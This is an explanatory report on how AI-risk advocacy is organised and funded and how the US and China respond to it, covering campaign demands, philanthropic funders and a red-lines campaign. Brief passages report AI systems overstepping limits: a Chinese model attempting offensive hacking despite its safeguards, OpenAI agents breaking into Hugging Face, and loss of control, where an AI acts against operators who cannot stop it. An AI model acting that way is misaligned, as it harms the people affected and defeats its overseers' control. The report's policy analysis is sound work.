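# How international AI-risk advocacy is organised and funded, and how rival states respond to it

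## Who campaigns on AI risk, and what they ask of governments

AI-risk advocacy is organised effort outside government to get states or companies to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence. It ranges from open letters and street protests to private briefings for ministers, and it mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most advocacy organisations and their donors are in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The leading developers of frontier AI are in the United States and China, rival states that compete for security and power and whose officials distrust each other's proposals. Russia is a third rival in military matters.

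If campaigners persuade Congress to hold back American laboratories but nobody persuades Beijing, Chinese laboratories will carry on. Any danger from the most advanced systems will still arrive, some months later, and the United States will have lost its lead. A Chinese official can reason the same way about Washington. The argument does not apply to every rule, because a country that makes its own companies test their models protects its citizens from those models whatever happens abroad. Even *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which favours an international halt to frontier development, lists how far a halt must be international, and how soon, as an open research question.

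By late 2026 the American lead over China in AI was small. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had then examined, was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. Stanford University's AI Index found the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026), though a small difference in score can still represent months of work. In September Washington and Beijing agreed to a regular government dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026).

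### The risks

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, regard this as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and they think human extinction would probably follow. They define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities.

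Misuse is the danger that people might use a model to make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, saw a limited form of this in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attempted offensive hacking and that its safeguards did not prevent it. In one of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The strongest American models got further on average, reaching step 28.5 compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, and the public versions keep them on. Moonshot also planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which would let anyone with enough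 hardware run it in any country.

Other campaigns concern military uses of AI. Some address autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Others address nuclear command, where campaigners fear that software used to detect an attack or advise on a response will give leaders a false picture or too little time to decide. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz).

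Campaigners disagree about which of these matters most. AI scientists differ over whether powerful systems could ever threaten humanity, and how soon (Sheehan, 2024, *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*). Some people in AI policy think the focus on catastrophe distracts from present harms, such as biased sentencing algorithms and AI-driven targeting in war. Terminology also causes confusion because the Chinese *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a Chinese text on "AI safety" may be about runaway systems, hackers or politically sensitive content.

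The risks people worry about most affect which remedy they prefer. Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures against each danger: a worldwide halt, a race by the US government to control AI, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects. They rate misuse, such as by terrorists, a low risk in every future except light regulation. On these ratings, someone worried only about misuse would have no reason to prefer the halt to the American race, even though Barnett and Scher rate the race as highly dangerous for loss of control, war and the entrenchment of an authoritarian regime. The ratings are their own judgement, and someone who thinks loss of control unlikely would rate the futures differently.

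### The actors

Funders decide which groups can hire staff and for how long. One of the largest is Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Mass-membership campaigns bring in supporters and public attention. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises volunteers in several countries to protest and to lobby legislators for a pause in frontier AI development. Some groups have several roles, such as the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that makes grants, runs campaigns and circulates open letters.

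Expert institutes write the arguments and draft policies that others promote. MIRI, founded in 2000, spent most of its history on technical research before shifting towards policy and public communication from mid-2023. Barnett and Scher's agenda came out of that shift and sets out about 400 research questions on how the world might restrict dangerous AI. They want a global halt, but they address their work largely to the US national security community, an audience that a Californian institute can hope to reach but also the one most likely to make Chinese officials wary. China has its own expert bodies, which are closer to the state. The state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote a 2024 report that called on governments to fund safety research and share its results as a public good.

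Convenors bring together scientists from rival states. The best-known example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, signed a joint statement at its first meeting in late 2023, along with three other Chinese scientists and their foreign peers. Diplomats call this a Track 2 dialogue because the participants are scientists, scholars or former officials who cannot commit their states to anything. Talks between governments are Track 1. American and Chinese officials held their first round on AI under the new arrangement in September 2026, within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

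Track 2 meetings matter only if participants take the conclusions back to their governments. The hope is that the scientists will form what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts, often from several countries, whose shared understanding of a problem shapes policy. Each scientist would advise their own government, and the advice would converge because the scientists had already convinced one another. Sheehan gives a reason to think this could work better in China than in the United States. Chinese academics sit on government advisory bodies and officials consult them when writing policy, while in Washington technology executives often dominate the debate.

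Those executives and their staff also campaign. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that on 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in which he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Wang asked AI researchers to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, reposted the essay and added her own demands for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Such warnings are hard to weigh as evidence. People who earn a living from a technology have a reason to play down its dangers, which makes their warnings more credible. But a warning can also advertise how powerful the product is, and strict rules may suit a large company better than its smaller competitors.

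Other groups oppose regulation. Leading the Future, an American political committee, supports candidates who favour light rules. It started in 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its allies cite the rivalry with China, which also worries the campaigners for regulation, and argue that restrictions slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump similarly said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said that the technology needs watching.

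### The demands

These groups ask governments for measures that range from publishing a report to permanently giving up a technology. Stronger measures require a rival state to give up more. They also require it to let outsiders see more of its laboratories and armed forces, because a stronger promise needs stronger verification that the parties are doing what they agreed to do. One country can sensibly adopt the weaker measures alone, but adopting the stronger ones depends increasingly on what the other side does.

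Disclosure asks companies to publish their safety plans, test results and accidents, or to report them to a government. Nobody has to stop building anything. What a rival state loses is secrecy, since an honest accident report shows a competitor what a system can do and where its defences are weak. Checking means finding out what a report leaves out, which is harder than confirming what it contains. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is disclosure between governments. ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, set the two official announcements side by side: the White House wrote of "SI incidents" and China's State Council of "AI incidents", and neither passage defines an incident. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the official "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is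 wider than superintelligence in the campaigners' sense.)

Testing goes further, because someone examines the model before its public release. The developer gives up time and, if the examiner is foreign, reveals some of its best work. A rival can test models with published weights without permission. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud machines of its choosing, and the results depended heavily on who chose the tests. DeepSeek's published results put the model about level with American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's tests, some of them non-public, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, which answers the charge that it picked unflattering ones, but a Chinese reader still has to trust an American agency about tests that nobody outside can inspect. Testing a closed or unreleased model would require access that no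 laboratory gives a rival state lightly, and inspectors would also have to confirm that the version they tested is the version in use. Sharing methods requires giving up much less than sharing models, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue with China to produce that kind of sharing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

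A red line is a use or capability of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. The scientists' dialogue recommended several for frontier models when it met in Beijing in March 2024, and the signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer. Military red lines often slow decisions down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries, and a rule that keeps a person in every decision takes away some of that advantage. Trump and Xi nonetheless agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no written statement from the talks that mentions the agreement, and neither government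 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Inspectors who can count missiles would struggle to establish whether an officer weighed a decision or pressed a button because the screen recommended it.

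A coordinated slowdown would limit how fast laboratories in all the leading countries advance. Barnett and Scher divide the idea into two steps. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier development on demand. They would later use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium lasting until researchers have good reason to believe they can proceed without catastrophe, which might take decades. The division has a political purpose, since a government that doubts the danger of runaway AI may still want the power to stop, for instance to keep dangerous models from terrorists. The sacrifice would be unequal, though, because the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, while China would have to accept second place for as long as the halt lasted. Sheehan writes that Chinese policy advisers often invoke an old party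 phrase that says failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

To verify a slowdown, inspectors would mainly have to monitor chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, so a large project is hard to hide now, though Barnett and Scher caution that this could change. Export controls, the legal limits on selling technology abroad, complicate the campaigners' proposals. Washington first restricted the sale of advanced chips to China in 2022, and in late 2026 it also blocked Chinese companies from renting them in third countries, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. An international chip register would help inspectors check that nobody was cheating on a slowdown, but it would also show Washington how well its restrictions were working, so Beijing has good reason to be wary of it. Counting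 chips is also getting harder. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips, and Alibaba is training its next flagship model on chips of its own.

The most far-reaching demand is a ban on superintelligence. Rival states would have to give up the military and economic advantages they expect from it, whereas under a slowdown each could still hope to build it eventually. The state that thinks it is closest would give up the most. Sheehan expected the pressure to be first to become immense if such systems were near, and in 2024 he called binding agreements on frontier AI a long shot. There is also no agreed test for distinguishing superintelligence from frontier AI, so inspectors would have to recognise a forbidden system before it existed, from the size of a data centre or the direction of a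 research programme. They would also have to guard against stolen weights and leaked algorithms, because either could let a small group continue from where a large laboratory had stopped. Inspections could never end, since a single hidden project that succeeded would defeat the ban.

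## Where the money comes from and how it reaches campaigns

Most of the money behind AI-risk advocacy originally came from shares in technology companies. The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Others include Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype; Eric Schmidt, who ran Google; and a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who made the largest gift to the Future of Life Institute. The next group of donors will probably come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and their money is likely to go to many groups that test, criticise or want to restrict those companies' models.

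### From a fortune to a campaign

Wealthy donors usually fund campaigns indirectly, by giving shares or cash to a foundation or to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor later recommends grants. American donors can claim the tax deduction when they make this gift, even if the money takes years to reach a campaign. Moskovitz and Tuna have given more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. They rely on Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded, to find recipients and recommend grants.

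Coefficient Giving's staff sometimes publish a call for proposals but more often look for recipients themselves. A typical grant in their AI work now needs approval from the person who investigated it and one colleague, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up an institute, and the staff approved $10 million for it 12 days after their first conversation about it.

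Tallinn spreads the choice among more people. Each round of his Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a panel of part-time recommenders, who estimate how much good each additional sum would do at each applicant. Software simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend a budget, and the funders decide how much weight each recommender gets. One enthusiastic recommender can therefore win money for a project that the others would not have funded. But applicants usually need a quick "speculation grant" before a panel evaluates them. About 40 people have budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for these grants, and more than 95% of the applications that past panels evaluated had already received one, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest by a platform that itself makes grants.

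Recipients often pass money on. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants of its own, worth $9.15 million. BlueDot has other donors, so nobody can trace a particular grant to a particular donor.

In Europe, money reaches campaigns on legislation through a similar chain. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* lists the Dutch lottery foundation Postcode Loterij among the fund's donors, along with the American Hewlett Foundation and Omidyar Group. The fund's grantees have campaigned for legal protection against biometric surveillance and social scoring, so money from Dutch lottery tickets can help pay for campaigns in Brussels.

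### What US law allows and makes public

Most American research and advocacy groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets their donors deduct gifts. These charities may not support or oppose candidates, and they may lobby only as a small part of their work. A charity can instead opt for a fixed limit, which lets it spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying and a falling share of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year.

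In tax law, lobbying means trying to influence specific legislation. A charity is not lobbying when it publishes a call for a pause in AI development without referring to a bill, or when it briefs White House officials on export controls. Much AI-risk advocacy counts as research or education. The rule is stricter for private foundations, which pay a heavy tax on any lobbying they fund and so cannot earmark grants for it. They can still give a charity general support, and the charity can then lobby within its own limit.

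A social-welfare group under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit. It may also back candidates, as long as this is not its main activity. Its donors cannot deduct their contributions from their taxable income. A super PAC exists to influence elections. It can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

The disclosure rules leave large gaps. Charities and social-welfare groups file an annual return, Form 990, which shows their income, spending, senior salaries and larger grants to American organisations, often many months late. They do not have to publish their donors' names. Private foundations must name their donors and list every grant, but money that passes through a donor-advised fund is hard to trace because the charity that holds the fund does not report which donor recommended which grant. Super PACs must name everyone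 who gives more than $200. If the donor is a social-welfare group, the public sees the group's name but usually not the names of its donors.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a social-welfare group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder). The gift is public because Anthropic announced it; the group would not have had to name its donor on its tax return. Foundations cannot pay for election campaigns, so individuals do. One AI safety researcher said on an online forum that he had given $129,000 in 2025, more than his income that year, to two candidates and other political work on AI safety.

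### The main funders

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new specialists in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. But in September Coefficient said it was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. It attributes the acceleration to its growing belief that transformative AI could arrive within a few years and its wish to prepare groups for an influx of new donors.

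Recipients' budgets will grow more slowly than the headline figure suggests because some commitments are spread over several years. The research group Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three. Manifund found that Coefficient's public grants database omits the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution.

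SFF is much smaller. It recommended $34.3 million across 88 grants in 2025 and $63.1 million across 115 in its main round of 2026. Tallinn was its only funder until 2026, when Moskovitz joined him and paid $29 million of the $63.1 million. The round had three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. SFF had expected to give $2 million to $4 million through the Freedom Track but recommended $31.2 million, the most of any track. The head of the company that runs SFF's rounds admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

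The Future of Life Institute's wealth comes from one gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it a large holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, which the institute valued at about $665 million. Manifund counts eight grants from the institute in 2025, worth $7.08 million in total, including $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1 million for HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company. The institute also runs its own campaigns, so its grants don't show how much it spends on advocacy. It pays online creators to make content about AI, and since September 2026 it has favoured material on loss of control, worsening harms from advanced systems and what it calls the industry's "race-to-replace".

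Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025. It mostly pays for academic research, and its wider AI programme supports work that makes AI more capable. The European AI & Society Fund funds work closer to campaigning. It has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to groups in 27 countries, less than half the size of a single grant Redwood received from Coefficient in November 2025. Its grantees also have different concerns, such as discrimination, children's use of chatbots and data centres' electricity use.

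### How concentrated the money is

Manifund's digest is the most useful basis for a calculation, though many of its figures are estimates. A dash means the digest gives no figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 |
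| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient supplied $409 million of AI safety funding in 2025, or 72% of the total. That includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and without that fund its share is still 67%. Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the results. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800 on this scale, and AI safety funding in 2025 scores about 5,400.

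Coefficient's expected share falls to 54% in 2026, but the real fall is probably smaller, because several of the other figures are targets. Some money may also be counted twice, since Coefficient gives to other funders on the list. More importantly, the table lists money by institution, and one donor can fund several institutions. Moskovitz paid for almost half of SFF's main round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that works in a similar way. Coefficient's staff expected about $1 billion of their AI grants in 2026 to come from Good Ventures alone, according to their post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Moskovitz and his wife, who fund Good Ventures, therefore supply more than half of the money in the table.

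Other funders work on AI's effects on society without calling it AI safety, and Moskovitz's money does not dominate this funding. In 2025, a group of American foundations called Humanity AI announced $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, to give civil society more influence over AI. The Packard Foundation is giving it $2.3 million. Campaigns about jobs or surveillance can therefore approach several large foundations, while those about loss of control have Coefficient and a few much smaller donors.

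A rougher estimate, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts Western AI safety philanthropy at $250 million to $600 million a year. Manifund's total for 2025 is near the top of that range. Coefficient alone committed more than $250 million in 2025, so the low end fits only an earlier year or a narrower definition of AI safety. The newsletter's author also predicts that giving will pass $1 billion by next year, once Anthropic and OpenAI have gone public. If Coefficient kept to its plans, its commitments alone passed $1 billion in 2026, even without the share sales.

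Nobody publishes a figure for advocacy alone. Coefficient put $157 million into technical safety research in 2025, up from $46 million the year before, and the rest of its $351 million went to security and training. It gives no comparable total for policy work. The advocacy money that can be identified is smaller, and includes Anthropic's $20 million political gift and the European fund's few million euros a year. Research and training probably receive several times as much as campaigning, but the accounts are too incomplete to calculate a firm ratio.

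Research funding and policy funding are also hard to separate. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces that the research group FAR.AI will hire more scientists and set up a team to work with policymakers in Britain, the United States and the European Union. People who train on research grants may also later advise governments. Berger claimed credit for this in 2024, writing that policymakers would have reacted more slowly to chatbots without Coefficient's grantees, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. This is a funder's view of its own success, but it shows that Coefficient regards training as a route to political influence.

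### How grants shape campaigns

Funders can influence what campaigners demand through the topics they list in calls for proposals, because applicants describe their work in those terms. Coefficient's call on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, listed six subject areas. One was technical AI governance, with examples such as tracking computing power and securing model weights, according to the copy kept by Granted AI. Another was developing policy proposals in enough detail for officials to adopt them. A group with a plan for monitoring chips could apply without rewording it, while a group that organises marches would have found it harder to show how its work fitted.

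Other calls separate catastrophic AI risk from poverty more sharply. Coefficient's Project Tailwind offers founders of new organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million, but it automatically rejects ideas unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A separate call, worth $10 million to $30 million, covers health and living standards, especially in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) says this call will not pay for new AI tools. Someone concerned about AI and poverty can therefore get money from Coefficient, but much less is available.

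Coefficient's staff have also moved away from open calls, closing one to spend more time seeking out founders for projects nobody had proposed. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists some of the gaps they want to fill, including policy advocacy in countries that funders have neglected. Seeking out founders may well fill gaps that applicants had missed, but it also means the funder increasingly decides which projects should exist. Berger has warned his staff against thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

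Smaller funders also affect which groups survive. The Long-Term Future Fund used to give $5 million to $6 million a year, mostly in small grants to individuals and new projects. It gave $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly attributed this to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. For a time, little-known campaigners had one fewer place to apply, though a successor fund has since opened and some of the managers still make grants elsewhere.

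Some work falls outside what the largest donor will fund. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that some conservative groups could do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. Good Ventures has said that it would consider a wider range of right-of-centre work, case by case. A December 2024 forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, identifies another gap in think tanks outside the United States that do not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. It estimates that there are probably more than 20 of these. This matters for any campaign that needs to persuade several governments, because an American grant can damage the credibility of the local groups best placed to make the case.

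SFF is more open to far-reaching demands. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws, off-switches and committees with a veto. Its limits concern how campaigners behave. The company that runs SFF's rounds does not want to recommend work that would predictably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI, or to deal with people who promote violence. In October 2026 SFF withdrew its recommendation for one researcher, John Wentworth, over public statements it found objectionable. Most people would accept a rule against promoting violence, but "inflame" is vague enough to make a protest group cautious about its slogans.

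Critics think the result is a movement that avoids confronting AI companies. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Much of AI safety funding grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that encourages people to give where their money does the most good. The forum essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* compares safety groups to a research institute that evaluates drugs with a drug company's money. The researchers may be honest and the drugs may work, but the institute gradually loses the ability to report that a drug does not work. No one has to order this, because groups whose work suits the donor grow and the others shrink.

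This second argument is more persuasive because, unlike Elmore's accusation, it does not depend on anybody's secret motives. A grant refusal could reflect a wish to protect Anthropic or a belief that street protests do little good, and Coefficient says it turns down many proposals that it considers good. Comparing how often groups with different demands win grants could test the essay's claim, but outsiders cannot do this because Coefficient does not publish the applications it rejects.

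Coefficient concedes much of the criticism. It describes itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It admits it was slow to see that technical safety research had become more useful, and it was glad that the smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had paid for some in the meantime. It advises more than 20 other donors and has sometimes offered to match their gifts so that grantees depend on it less. It also points out that many policy groups want only a minority of their money from any one source. These steps help, but Coefficient's advice to other donors probably reflects much the same judgements as its own grants.

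### Wealth from AI companies

The links between AI safety donors and AI companies are old and often personal. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a little-known nonprofit laboratory. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. According to Longterm Wiki's page on Dustin Moskovitz, he and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, but a wiki is a weak source for this, and the claim should be treated as unconfirmed.

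Owning shares in a company does not determine what a donor will fund. Tallinn invested in Anthropic but also supports speed limits and off-switches for AI, which could cost the company a great deal of money. Because the public cannot see how donors weigh such interests, funders and grantees have written rules.

On 22 October 2026 Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures will by default give the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. The stated purpose is to keep Coefficient's AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in companies that the policies would affect. According to Manifund, the malaria charity says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

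This is a real safeguard, since Coefficient will gain nothing if a company it has invested in escapes regulation. But the words "by default" allow exceptions, and the arrangement applies to investments made by Coefficient and Good Ventures, so it may not cover shares that a donor owns personally. A separate policy forbids Coefficient Giving's staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list or trading on inside information, but a ban on trading does not require anyone to sell shares they already own.

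The groups that receive the money have very different policies on accepting it from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests what AI models can do, refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees when Transformer looked into it in early 2026. The Astralis Foundation, which funds work in Europe and Asia, takes nothing from major AI companies or their staff.

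These rules will matter more if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Anthropic's seven co-founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer calculated would be about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, also counted Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation, and estimated the total charitable assets at about $370 billion. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would donate $37 billion annually.

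Most of that money would go to other causes, such as global health. But if only 5% went to AI safety, that share would equal everything the funders in the table expected to give in 2026. The money might never arrive, though, since share prices can fall and donors can change their minds.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that this dependence carries a risk. OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to investigate after its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Redwood depends on philanthropic money. In TNW's view, a sharp fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for such investigations just when they were most needed. The argument applies more to the future than to the present, because Redwood's grant came from Coefficient, and most of Coefficient's money comes from a Facebook fortune. But a group that doubles its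 staff on Anthropic donations would be exposed to this risk, and would also have a reason to hope that Anthropic's share price holds up.

Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked Berger about the concern, and he replied, "We’re definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He argued that philanthropists have to step in because governments move too slowly to build this kind of expertise and companies should not regulate themselves. His argument explains why private donors should fund the work, but not why donors who own AI shares would be suitable funders.

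The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, which includes the safety of AI models. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under that programme. By 1 November it had not published a list, so outsiders could not check whether any of the money had gone to groups that want to restrict OpenAI.

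## How open letters and coalitions are put together

An open letter costs little compared with research and training, which take most of the money. The organisers need a short text, a website and enough famous names for newspapers to report it. It is harder to build an advocacy coalition, a set of organisations and individuals who campaign for a shared demand, and harder still to get governments to act on that demand. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which began in September 2025, is a useful case because its organisers gave governments a deadline of the end of 2026.

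### Drafting, signing and launching

Three organisations started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to its launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris nonprofit that does technical research and advises on policy; The Future Society, founded in 2014, which advises policymakers in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Another 20 organisations joined as partners. CeSIA and The Future Society now manage the campaign, with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society as lead organisers. The organisers do not say who drafted the text, which is about 180 words long.

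More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by launch day, so the organisers must have approached them privately. The names suggest that they started with people they or their partners already knew. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, many had also signed the scientists' 2024 Beijing statement on red lines. Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI, signed, and so did several other Berkeley professors. Juan Manuel Santos and Mary Robinson, former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, both belong to The Elders, a group of former leaders, and one contact in such a group can bring in several signatures. Ahmet Üzümcü, another signatory, used to run the body that enforces the international ban on chemical weapons. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too, but the companies' chief executives did not.

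The UN General Assembly was an obvious place to launch the call, since heads of government and foreign ministers travel to New York for it every September and reporters follow them. The UN had also just created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the organisers wanted both to take up red lines. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call on 22 September at a meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. Three days later the organisers presented it at an AI Safety Connect event at UN headquarters. AI Safety Connect was a friendly host because, according to Communications of the ACM, two co-founders of The Future Society had started it.

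The American government, by contrast, told the Security Council that same week that it opposed all multilateral initiatives to govern AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. American opposition would probably stop the call from changing policy, according to Transformer.

### What governments had agreed as the deadline arrived

The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organisers suggested that governments could endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February, the UN's scientific panel could publish a brief on which ones were technically clear, and the Global Dialogue could settle a list in July. By December, either the General Assembly would invite treaty negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. Even this plan would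 only have begun negotiations by the deadline, well short of the enforceable agreement the letter called for.

Governments did not follow the organisers' plan. The organisers held a workshop in Delhi during the Indian summit but report no endorsement of red lines there. All 193 UN member states had a seat at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, but the next session is not until May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

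The nearest thing to the coalition of willing states is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched on 21 September 2026. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore a new institution that would bring governments together whenever an AI system crossed certain capability thresholds. They left the thresholds to be negotiated later. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

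Britain and France did sign the next text, on 9 November, along with seven other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains a commitment that resembles one of the campaign's proposed red lines, a ban on developing any AI system that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of it. The developers promised "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". This commits them to installing shutdown mechanisms but does not forbid a system on which those mechanisms might fail. The words "within their control" also exclude any copy that someone else runs, which matters for companies that publish their models' weights.

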